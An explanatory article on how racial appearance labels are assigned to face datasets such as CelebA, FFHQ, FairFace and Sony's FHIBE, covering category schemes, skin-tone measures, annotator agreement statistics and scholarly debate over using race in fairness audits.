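# Racial appearance labels in face datasets: how far they can be trusted and what harm they can do

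## What a racial appearance label is and where face datasets get one

A racial appearance label is the racial category, such as "Black", "White" or "Asian", that an observer or a computer program assigns to a face in a photograph. Researchers add these labels to large collections of face images to check whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with one group than with another, to measure each group's share of a collection, or to test whether a trained model reveals facts about the people in its training images. CelebA and FFHQ, two of the best-known collections, were released without race labels, so anyone who needs them has to add them by eye or with software.

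The word "race" can refer to how a person identifies, how strangers see them, where their ancestors lived, or what colour their skin appears. For example, a photograph might show a woman in Lima whose great-grandparents emigrated from Japan. She might identify as Latina, or as both Latina and Asian. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) note in *FairFace*, the paper that introduced a large dataset of race-labelled faces, that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be of Latino ethnicity. Most strangers who saw only the photograph would probably say she is East Asian. Her ancestors lived in Japan and, for the last century, in Peru. Her skin appears fairly light in the photograph, though different lighting would change that.

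None of those answers is wrong, but none can replace the others. The photograph is direct evidence of her skin colour, as the camera recorded it, and of how strangers see her, since they are reacting to it. It does not show her identity or ancestry. A viewer can guess at them from her face, and in some populations such guesses would often be right, but a researcher can only learn how often by asking people.

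*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) distinguishes between the box a person ticks on an official form, the person's own sense of identity, the race the person believes others see ("reflected race"), bodily markers such as skin colour, and the race an onlooker records ("observed race"). By these definitions, the labels in FairFace are observed race. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), prefer the term "perceived race" because people can belong to several races and perception depends heavily on culture and geography. "Observed race" and "perceived race" both mean the same as "racial appearance label".

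Perception also depends on who is looking. Hill's analysis of interviews from the early 1990s, cited in *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), found that White interviewers recorded African American respondents' skin as darker than African American interviewers did. African American interviewers showed the opposite pattern with White respondents. The effect may differ in size for face datasets, because the interviewers judged skin tone in person, while annotators choose a racial category for a photograph. The finding is still a reason to want to know who the annotators were.

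A program can compute skin colour from the pixels, but skin colour is not a substitute for a racial appearance label. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured it across their race groups and found that it could not distinguish East Asian from White faces. They also note that it changes with the lighting, and in the same person over time. Skin tone also varies within a racial category. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports skin tone separately for the generated faces that a classifier labelled Black, and finds that some image generators produce a wider range of tones within a race than others do. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) also treats race and skin tone as separate variables, using one program to assign race and another to measure skin tone from the same photographs.

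### Terms for judging a label

An annotator is a person whom researchers pay or ask to label images. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Face classifiers are usually neural networks trained on images that annotators have already labelled. To score a classifier, a researcher compares its output for each image with a reference label. Computer vision papers tend to call this label "ground truth", which can make it sound more certain than it is. Kärkkäinen and Joo use the phrase for a category on which at least two of three crowd workers agreed.

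Accuracy is the share of faces for which the classifier's label matches the reference label. It does not show which groups the mistakes fall on. A confusion matrix does, by counting how often the classifier gave each possible answer for each reference label. The example below uses invented numbers for a classifier that has labelled 1,000 faces.

| Reference label | Classifier: Black | Classifier: White | Classifier: other | Total |
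|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| White | 5 | 655 | 40 | 700 |
| Other | 15 | 60 | 125 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 720 | 180 | 1,000 |

The matches lie on the diagonal and total 80 + 655 + 125 = 860, so the accuracy is 86%. The classifier matches the reference label for about 94% of the White faces, but only 80% of the Black faces and 62.5% of the rest. A program that always output "White" would be 70% accurate.

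A match means only that two labels agree. If annotators produced the reference labels by looking at photographs, accuracy measures how well the program reproduces the annotators' judgments, not whether those judgments were right. Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling of the same face gives the same answer. For instance, when Maluleke and colleagues had new crowd workers label 1,000 faces from FairFace, the workers' answers agreed with FairFace's own labels 76% of the time. Validity is how well a label measures what its user says it measures.

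A label's validity therefore depends on what it is used to claim. If a hundred annotators all call the woman in Lima East Asian, the label is perfectly reliable. It is also a valid record of how those annotators see her, but it may be wrong about how she identifies, and adding annotators won't fix that. Poor reliability is harder to interpret for these labels than for a thermometer. Some disagreement comes from carelessness or a bad photograph, but some may arise because observers see the same face differently, in which case there is no single appearance for the label to capture.

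### Four datasets and the people in them

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It contains 202,599 celebrity photographs from the internet, showing 10,177 people, or about twenty photographs each. These counts come from the university's laboratory, MMLab, in its description of *CelebA-Dialog*, a later edition with captions. Each image is labelled with the positions of five facial landmarks and 40 yes/no attributes, including eyeglasses, blond hair, smiling, "Male", "Young" and "Attractive".

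None of CelebA's 40 attributes is race. The closest is "Pale Skin", though a researcher without race labels might also be tempted to use "Narrow Eyes", "Big Lips" or "Big Nose". All four would be poor substitutes because they invite stereotypes and depend at least partly on the observer. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the CelebA attributes by how much they depend on the observer, and puts "Pale Skin" in a middle group and the other three in the subjective group, along with "Attractive".

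The labels came from what Liu and colleagues call a "professional labeling company". *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests, reports from emails with Liu that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work over three months. The essay puts their pace at around 50 decisions a minute, which looks too high. Some eight million labels divided among 50 people is about 160,000 each, or roughly four a minute over ninety eight-hour days. The pace would be near 50 only if about a dozen people labelled every image, which the essay does not mention. Four a minute is manageable, so haste alone is a weak reason to distrust the labels. A better reason is that outsiders know little about the process. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) note that the documentation gives little information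 on who assigned the labels, how they settled ambiguous cases or how consistent they were. For that reason they treat even "Male" as a perceived category. The attributes record how young annotators in one country saw the celebrities, who had no say in the labels.

CelebA-HQ is a sharper subset of CelebA, made to supply the large images needed to train a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce new images resembling those it has seen. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) describes the procedure. The original photographs ranged from 43 × 55 pixels to 6732 × 8984. The makers passed all 202,599 through one neural network that removes compression damage and another that multiplies the resolution by four, cropped them around the eyes and mouth, and resized them to 1024 × 1024. Then they ranked the results with a score that penalises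 blur and kept the best 30,000. They did not balance the selection by race, so its racial proportions may differ from CelebA's. A network also reconstructed some of the fine detail in the faces, which matters if a label is supposed to be based on skin. CelebA-HQ keeps CelebA's 40 attributes, which do not include race.

FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) consists of face pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, collected 70,000 faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels under permissive licences, and acknowledge that the set inherits "all the biases of that website". They used crowd workers only to remove the occasional statue, painting or photograph of a photograph. The dataset's page, NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, lists the information that accompanies each picture, which includes the photographer's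 name, the title, the licence, dates, a country and landmark positions. There is no race field, and the country, which is blank in the page's example, is where the photograph was taken.

Nobody asked the people in FFHQ how they identify racially. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, traced the faces to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts and found that neither the photographers nor the subjects had given explicit consent. Harvey also reproduces age labels from a later dataset derived from FFHQ. By those labels, about 12,600 of the faces belong to people under 18, many of whom were too young at the time to answer a question about racial identity.

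FairFace is the only one of the four datasets built for the purpose. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 images, mostly from Flickr, and avoided relying on celebrities and politicians. Crowd workers then sorted the faces into seven race groups by appearance, so here too the people in the photographs did not report their own race.

### What the labels are for

A bias audit compares how a system performs on different groups, so it needs each face to be labelled with the correct group. In an early example, *Fairness GAN* (2018), Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues had to add a light-or-dark skin label to CelebA by hand. Their classifier for the dataset's "Attractive" attribute missed 31% of the darker-skinned faces that the original annotators had marked attractive, compared with 19% of the lighter-skinned ones. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558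 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 16 used CelebA, the only face dataset among the nine most used.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is, and the invented matrix above shows how. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 10% of the faces whose reference label is Black and on 2% of all others, and the auditor has only the classifier's labels to group them by. Of the 100 faces that the classifier calls Black, 80 have that reference label. The failure rate the auditor finds in this group is

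0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

Among the faces that the classifier calls White, the rate barely changes, to about 2.1%. The measured gap is therefore 6.3 percentage points, while the true gap is 8. This calculation assumes that, within each group, the system is no more likely to fail on a mislabelled face than on any other. If bad lighting causes both the system's failures and the mislabelling, the measured gap could be either too large or too small.

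Labels used to describe a dataset's make-up only need to give the right totals, and individual mistakes may cancel. The classifier in the matrix labels 100 faces Black, which is the correct total, although 20 of those labels are wrong. But the sample has to be random, and the categories have to be ones the reader cares about. NVIDIA's *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, the page for a face generator trained on FFHQ, lists the use of images "of different ages and races" among its measures against bias. That is true but doesn't give the proportions. When Maluleke and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 random FFHQ images, the workers labelled 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. Sampling error on the 4% is a little over one percentage point each way, so chance doesn't explain the shortage of Black faces. The 27% combines groups as different as Koreans and Lebanese people, so it doesn't show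 how many of the faces are South Asian.

Privacy tests need the most valid labels. In an attribute inference attack, someone tries to learn an undisclosed trait of a person from the behaviour of a trained model. There is good reason to think race could leak this way, because Liu and colleagues found that a network trained only to tell people apart, without race labels, had formed internal units that responded to race and gender. But to call the result a breach of privacy, the tester needs a reference label for the trait the person kept private. If annotators chose the reference labels by looking at photographs, a successful attack recovers how a face looks to strangers. A claim about how people identify needs labels that those people gave for themselves, and none of the four datasets has any. The tester also has to report the accuracy of blind guessing. On the 1,000 invented faces, an attack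 with 72% accuracy would be two percentage points better than guessing "White" every time.

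## Choosing what to record: race, ancestry or skin tone

Most researchers who label face datasets use racial categories. Some prefer skin tone, which a program can estimate from the pixels, and a few ask people about their ancestry. The choice can change what an audit finds. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Sony AI tested a face recognition model on one set of photographs and grouped the results in several ways. The model performed worst on people with the lightest skin but best on people of European ancestry.

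### How many racial categories to use

Kärkkäinen and Joo based FairFace's categories on those of the US Census Bureau, which they list as White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They then separated subgroups that they thought looked clearly distinct, adding Middle Eastern and dividing Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian.

FairFace also treats Latino as a race. The paper defines race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity. It acknowledges that many people count Latino as an ethnicity, but says an observer can judge it from the face. Observers can do this for some faces at most. Annotators would probably label the woman in Lima East Asian, so FairFace's Latino group consists of people who look the way annotators expect Latin Americans to look.

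Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few images of them. The shortage may be partly due to where they looked. After labelling 7,125 random faces, they adjusted how many images they took from each country, and they later excluded the US and Europe because they already had enough White faces from there. This made the dataset less White but probably also reduced the chance of finding Native Americans. A classifier trained on the seven remaining groups will assign a Samoan or Navajo face to one of them, although none is correct.

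Many researchers use fewer categories. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial categories in computer vision, examines a common set of four: Asian, Black, White and South Asian. Maluleke and colleagues used three for FFHQ: white, Black and neither. The table shows roughly where FairFace's groups fit into each scheme.

| Seven categories (FairFace) | Four categories | Three categories |
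|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Black |
| White | White | White |
| Middle Eastern | Usually White | White or neither |
| Latino | No category | Any of the three |
| East Asian | Asian | Neither |
| Southeast Asian | Asian | Neither |
| Indian | South Asian | Neither |

Merging categories makes labels more consistent. If one annotator calls a Filipino man East Asian and another calls him Southeast Asian, their labels differ under the seven-category scheme but match under the four-category one. Merging also lets researchers compare datasets, which is why Kärkkäinen and Joo merged their own groups when they tested FairFace's classifier on older collections.

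The price is that a merged group can hide a problem. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 2% of East Asian faces and 12% of Southeast Asian faces, and the test set contains 900 East Asian and 100 Southeast Asian faces. The failure rate for "Asian" is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%,

which would worry few auditors. A researcher can merge fine categories later but can't split coarse ones without labelling the faces again. It is therefore usually better to collect the finer labels and merge them only when a comparison requires it, or when a group is too small to give a meaningful result.

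Adding categories only helps up to a point. *One Label, One Billion Faces* argues that no list of races, however long, can represent multiracial or racially ambiguous people. Racial categories can also put members of the same ethnic group in different races.

A partial remedy is to let labellers decline to choose. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people in a very large collection of captioned web images, using seven racial categories and an "unclear" option, and acknowledges that no set of categories could be objectively valid. To find examples of each race, the researchers searched for captions with racial keywords and kept a person only if three AI models all chose the race that the caption suggested. The examples should be consistent, but they probably lean towards people who fit a stereotype. An "unclear" option is most useful when researchers keep the unclear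 faces and report how many there are.

### Whether to use racial categories at all

Researchers have not settled on a common scheme of racial categories. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu (2023) found 14 different schemes in 60 papers. Some critics think the problem is more basic than which categories to use.

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a status that society assigns to people, and that in the United States the categories were unequal from the start. A 1790 law let immigrants become citizens only if they were "free white persons", and courts later had to decide who counted as white. Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, lost his case in 1922 because the court ruled that he was not Caucasian. The next year the court accepted that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, was Caucasian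 but ruled against him because it did not consider him white. Benthall and Haynes say that racial statistics can't be a stable "ground truth" about individuals because of this history.

They think this leaves designers with a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from a society in which race affects income, housing and arrests, and will reproduce those inequalities. For example, the COMPAS program, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, did not use race as an input, but it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. A system that uses racial categories may reduce such gaps, but it entrenches the categories by treating them as natural properties of people.

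Their way out is to have a program discover which groups a society keeps apart. They start from a standard index of residential segregation,

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If one of a city's two districts holds 90% of its white residents and 20% of its Black residents, D is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. A value of 0 would mean that the two groups are spread identically, and 1 that they share no district. The index needs race labels, so Benthall and Haynes propose replacing them with facts about each resident, such as physical features, class and national origin. The program would look for groups of people, defined by those facts, who live apart from one another. Designers could then use these groups to correct unfair systems without referring to race.

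This seems unlikely to work for a face dataset. FFHQ, for example, doesn't record where its subjects live, what they earn or whom they know, so a program couldn't use it to detect segregation.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree that the field has been too willing to accept racial statistics uncritically, but they reject replacing race with groups that capture housing segregation. People do sort one another by race, and a measure that replaces race does not address the effects of that sorting. The new groups may also be little use for studying policing or employment, and users would probably read them as races, just as customers of DNA-testing companies treat genetic ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings.

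An example from Benthall and Haynes's paper supports that last objection. Facebook used to infer an "ethnic affinity" for its US users from the pages and posts they engaged with, and insisted this was not the same as race. Journalists at ProPublica found that advertisers could still use it to stop Black, Asian and Hispanic people from seeing housing adverts.

Hanna and colleagues would keep race but treat it as several variables and choose the one that fits the outcome being studied. A shop guard deciding whom to follow reacts to appearance, so a study of racial profiling needs observed race. For a study of voting, self-identified race is a better fit. The wrong choice can hide a disparity. If guards follow everyone they see as Black, and some of those people identify as mixed-race or Latino, a study that groups customers by self-identified race will count part of the harm under those groups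 instead.

I find no better argument for racial appearance labels than this one, since most bias audits are meant to detect discrimination.

An appearance label can show which group a model's errors affect, but it may not explain those errors. A face recognition model works from pixels, not from the social categories a guard applies. Hanna and colleagues note that observed race and physical features are effectively the same for a computer vision system.

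Self-identified race isn't a fixed ground truth either. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner in which Americans who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to "darken" their race in surveys. Benthall and Haynes cite the same work but add that other researchers attribute the effect to measurement error.

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) go further than Hanna and colleagues. In *Position*, they argue that racial categorisation in machine learning is a "flawed premise". They object that the usual categories come from the United States and fit other places poorly, particularly Europe, where racial categories are not in common use. They also say that fixed categories erase mixed-race people and encourage the belief that race is biological. *Position* recommends dropping categorical race variables and recording the traits that drive discrimination in a given setting,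 such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Researchers would choose the traits together with the communities affected.

This makes sense for a hiring system, where an accent or a passport may matter more than a face. A photograph shows neither, so someone labelling faces would have only skin tone and facial features to record. Hanna and colleagues warn that measuring facial proportions recalls physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, and could encourage people to revive it. And if trait labels show that a system fails more often on people with dark skin and broad noses, the public will still want to know whether it fails Black people, which can't be answered without a racial category.

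Both sides of the dispute want better documentation. The race labels in the COMPAS debate came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and a journalist who worked on the original analysis told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had assigned them. Benthall and Haynes recommend storing each racial label with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. This takes little work for a new dataset, and it lets later users judge whether the labels suit their purpose.

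### Skin tone and hue

Recording skin tone avoids racial categories. Buolamwini and Gebru used it in *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial gender classifiers, because they considered race and ethnicity labels too unstable. They sorted faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns.

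*Beyond Skin Tone*, by Thong, Joniak and Xiang, explains why the Fitzpatrick scale is poorly suited to recording skin tone in face datasets. The scale began with four types for Caucasian skin, and types for brown and darker skin were added later. Its descriptions of burning and tanning are less useful for many Asian, Arab and African American people. Annotators misclassify skin, and their own backgrounds influence the type they choose. Using the scale also doesn't avoid the question of race, since up to half of dermatologists use it to describe race or ethnicity.

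The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten tones and was meant to represent darker skin better. Having more tones does not make it easier to choose between neighbouring ones. In Sony's tests, about 43,000 images from FACET, a Meta dataset that uses the scale, have a perceived-gender label, but the counts for the ten tones add up to about 134,000, so each image must appear under about three tones on average.

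A program can avoid the annotators by computing the individual typology angle, or ITA, from the pixels of the skin:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180° / π.

The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness (L\*), which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, with b\*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Under a common rule, angles above 28° count as light skin and the rest as dark. A face with L\* = 65 and b\* = 18 has an ITA of about 40°, so it counts as light. If the same person steps into the shade and L\* drops to 58 while b\* stays the same, the ITA falls to about 24° and the face counts as dark.

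Thong and colleagues distinguish the apparent skin colour in an image from a person's true skin colour, which scientists measure with an instrument held to the skin. Apparent colour is the right measure for testing how an image model responds to colour, because the model has no access to true colour. But it is wrong for finding out whether dark-skinned people get worse service, since good lighting can cause some of them to be labelled light-skinned.

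ITA also ignores the green-to-red dimension of colour. Thong and colleagues propose recording lightness together with the hue angle,

h\* = arctan(b\* / a\*),

where a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive). Skin with a hue angle above 55° counts as yellowish, and skin below it as reddish. They measured the faces in CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, using versions of the datasets that mark which pixels are skin, and counted a face as light if L\* was above 60.

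| Apparent skin colour | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and reddish | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellowish | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and reddish | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellowish | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced almost the same proportions. Classifiers were more likely to call a face smiling when the skin was redder, and feminine when it was lighter. An audit that recorded only how light or dark the skin was would have missed the effect of redness.

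The table also shows how poorly skin tone matches race. About 34% of FFHQ faces have dark apparent skin by this measure, but Maluleke and colleagues' crowd workers labelled only 4% of their FFHQ sample Black. The rest of the dark group must include many South Asian, Latino and White people, some of whom look dark only because of poor light. Tone also does not separate East Asian from White faces, as Kärkkäinen and Joo found. Hue may help a little, because groups with similar tones can differ in hue. But a model that fails on East Asian faces because of their shape could still pass a skin-colour audit.

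### Asking people about their ancestry

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) avoids scraping photographs and labelling strangers. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), a conversation with the project's leader, describes it as the first public, globally diverse, consent-based image dataset for testing bias. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

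The participants are adults who took or supplied the photographs themselves. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony's contractors paid participants at least the local minimum wage and that participants can withdraw their images later. Participants reported their own ancestry by choosing one or more of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, with 22 optional subregions such as Eastern Asia and the Caribbean. The woman in Lima could tick both Eastern Asia and South America, which describes her better than any single racial category would.

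Sony chose ancestry because no list of races or ethnicities means the same thing everywhere, while people around the world can understand a list of regions. France also has strict laws against collecting racial data. But *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* acknowledges that some people don't know their family's origins, and that ancestry may not match appearance. A white South African and a Zulu neighbour might both reasonably tick Southern Africa, although strangers would treat them very differently.

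The dataset's face verification results show how much the choice of measure matters. In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that two models accepted when the threshold was set so that they also accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Group | People | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 412 | 83% | 98% |
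| Lightest skin (type I) | 69 | 60% | 83% |
| African ancestry | 638 | 83% | 96% |
| Asian ancestry | 689 | 76% | 92% |
| European ancestry | 126 | 86% | 93% |
| Oceanian ancestry | 11 | 58% | 72% |

FaceNet's ancestry results suggest that the model does not work badly for White people, although its skin-tone results alone could give that impression. Its low score for the lightest-skinned group may arise because many people in that group have Asian ancestry, as the test includes over five times as many people with Asian as with European ancestry. Gender may also play a part, because FaceNet accepted only 60% of genuine matches for people who use "she", against 82% for people who use "he". The lightest group is also small, and its score has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The figure for Oceania is based on 11 people, too few to tell us much about the region.

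Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronoun and ancestry, but recruitment fell well short. Of the full images used in its tests, 5,249 show people with African ancestry and only 96 show people with Oceanian ancestry. Participants had to pass a short English test, and the project excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas. Sony's way of counting ancestry also makes comparisons between subregions less precise, because a person who ticked only "Africa" counts towards all five African subregions.

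The cost will put off most researchers. Hutiri and Hoag give about $308,500 for collecting the images and $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and the data platform. That comes to about $74 an image, not counting pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Collection alone cost about $30 an image, so collecting 70,000 images, as many as FFHQ has, would cost about $2.1 million. However much they spend, researchers can't add self-reported ancestry to CelebA or FFHQ unless someone finds and asks the people in them.

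FHIBE's terms also forbid researchers from using it to infer participants' race or to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation, the legal term for sorting people into groups based on bodily data. This means they can't use it to test a race classifier, but they may use it to compare a system's performance across ancestry groups.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Hanna and colleagues advise collecting more than one measure of race where possible. They reproduce a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches each dimension of race with the outcomes it suits. The table below does the same for common uses of face images.

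| Purpose | Measure that fits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a system treats people differently according to how strangers see them | Racial appearance label | Record who assigned the labels and which categories they could choose from |
| Describe the apparent racial make-up of a scraped dataset | Racial appearance label, with an "unclear" option | Do not present the shares as how people identify |
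| Test how an image model responds to skin colour | Apparent skin tone and hue, computed from pixels | Lighting changes both |
| Check whether dark-skinned people get worse service | True skin tone, measured on the skin or reported by the person | Pixels alone are not enough |
| Compare performance across people from many countries | Self-reported ancestry, with multiple answers allowed | Ancestry may not match appearance |
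| Compare a dataset with census figures | Self-identified race, using the census's own categories | Categories differ between countries and change over time |
| Test whether an attack reveals how people identify | Self-identified race, with multiple answers allowed | Annotators cannot supply it from a photograph |
| Study whether people feel discriminated against | The race they believe others see | Only the person can report it |

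## Collecting labels from annotators and measuring their agreement

Researchers who want to record racial appearance need people to label at least the first batch of faces. They usually show each face to a few crowd workers and keep the majority answer. FairFace is the best-known example. Its labels also matter beyond the dataset because many researchers use a classifier trained on them to label other faces.

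### How FairFace got its labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo posted the faces on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some of the faces were only 50 pixels wide. The procedure had five steps:

1. Three workers each chose a race group for the face.
2. If two or three of them chose the same group, it became the label.
3. If all three chose different groups, three new workers labelled the face.
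4. If the new workers did not agree either, the researchers discarded the face.
5. The researchers trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on the same dataset. Where its output differed from the label, they checked the label by hand.

Two of three workers can easily agree by chance. Suppose a face looks equally White, Latino and Middle Eastern, so that each worker in effect picks one of the three at random. The chance that all three workers give different answers is 6/27, or 22%. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't specify how many of the second trio had to agree. If two were enough again, this face would be discarded only about 5% of the time and would otherwise enter the dataset with an arbitrary label. Under the same rule, even workers who chose at random among all seven groups would have produced a label for about 63% of the faces.

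Most of the discarded faces have no obvious racial group. The remaining faces are therefore easier to label than those a system will process in use, and the workers' votes on them look more consistent than the votes on the original collection. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report how many faces they discarded or how often the workers agreed.

The check against a classifier is good at catching slips, such as a click on the wrong button, but it can't catch a habit that many workers share. If workers usually labelled light-skinned Latinos White, the classifier would learn to do the same, its output would match the labels, and nobody would review those faces again.

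The check also makes the labels agree more with the classifier. Suppose the labels and the classifier differ on 200 of 1,000 faces, and the person checking sides with the classifier on 100 of them. Agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Some of those changes are real corrections, but nobody rechecks the 800 labels that already matched the classifier. If someone later tests a similar classifier on the finished dataset, its score will include matches with labels that were changed to agree with the first one.

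### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of faces that two annotators label the same way. It can be high just because one label is very common. The invented table below shows how two annotators labelled the same 100 faces.

| First annotator | Second: White | Second: Black | Second: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62 | 2 | 6 | 70 |
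| Black | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 6 + 12 = 80 faces. But two people who used the labels in these proportions without looking at the faces would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find pₑ, multiply the two annotators' shares for each label and add up the results:

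pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.54.

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. If both annotators had used each label for a third of the faces, chance agreement would have been 0.33, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

This makes kappas hard to compare across datasets. The shares in the example are close to those in crowd workers' labels for FFHQ, so equally careful annotators would probably get a lower kappa there than on a balanced dataset. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, coders agreed on a figure's age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because they had put 88% of the figures in their twenties. They agreed on race or ethnicity just 68% of the time, yet kappa was higher, at 0.53. The researchers still considered that too low and left race out of their analysis.

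Many researchers describe kappa using verbal bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything from 0.81 is "almost perfect". The bands take no account of how common each label is. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of texts about social groups, reports kappas for two annotators who judged whether texts were relevant to each topic. Although they agreed on about 93.5% of the texts for both sexuality and skin tone, kappa was 0.871 for sexuality ("almost perfect") and 0.725 for skin tone ("substantial").

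Like accuracy, a single kappa doesn't show differences between groups. In the invented table, the second annotator agrees with 89% of the first annotator's White labels but only 60% of their Black labels.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. If n people label face i, and nᵢₖ of them choose label k, the agreement on that face is

Pᵢ = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Agreement on a face is the share of pairs of annotators who gave it the same label. With three annotators, it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 1/3 for a two-to-one vote and 0 for a three-way split. The average over all faces takes the place of pₒ, the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the votes.

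Discarding faces that annotators disagree on can inflate a dataset's kappa. Suppose three annotators are unanimous on 60% of faces, split two to one on 30% and disagree completely on 10%, with overall shares of 70, 10 and 20% as before. Average agreement is 0.6 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7, and kappa is 0.35. If the researcher deletes the three-way splits and recalculates, kappa rises to 0.46, even though no annotator has changed an answer.

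Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but can treat close ratings on an ordered scale as partial agreement. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators who used the ten-tone Monk scale chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but alpha was 0.935. Such a wide gap is possible only if most disagreements were between neighbouring tones, which alpha hardly penalised. Racial categories have no such order, so a high alpha for skin tone doesn't mean skin tone is easier to label than race.

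### What a majority vote hides

Suppose that 70% of the people who might label a face would call it White and 30% would call it Latino. With three annotators who answer independently, the chance that White wins is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

White therefore wins 78% of the time, but unanimously only 34% of the time. If the dataset contains just the winning label, its users can't tell this face from one that everybody sees as White.

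The effect also distorts totals. Across 100 faces like this one, about 70% of the votes would be for White and 30% for Latino, but the majority labels would be about 78 White and 22 Latino. Adding annotators makes this worse. With 25 per face, about 98 faces would be labeled White. The labels would be extremely repeatable, but a reader would conclude that the dataset contained almost no one who looks Latino.

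Majority voting makes sense when each face has one correct label that annotators sometimes miss. For racial appearance, a 70–30 split may be the most accurate description of how people see the face. Majority voting also assumes that one annotator's errors are unrelated to another's. Three people from the same town may judge faces in similar ways, so their unanimous vote is weaker evidence of how people elsewhere would see the face.

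### How often people agree

Maluleke and colleagues had 1,000 FairFace faces relabelled, and 76% of the new labels matched the originals, which is the closest thing FairFace has to an agreement score. Their workers had an easier task than FairFace's, because they chose only between Black, white, neither and "Cannot Determine", and they saw example photographs of each before they started. The researchers also hid ten obvious test faces in each batch, showed each one twice, and threw out the work of anyone who got fewer than eight right or was inconsistent on more than two.

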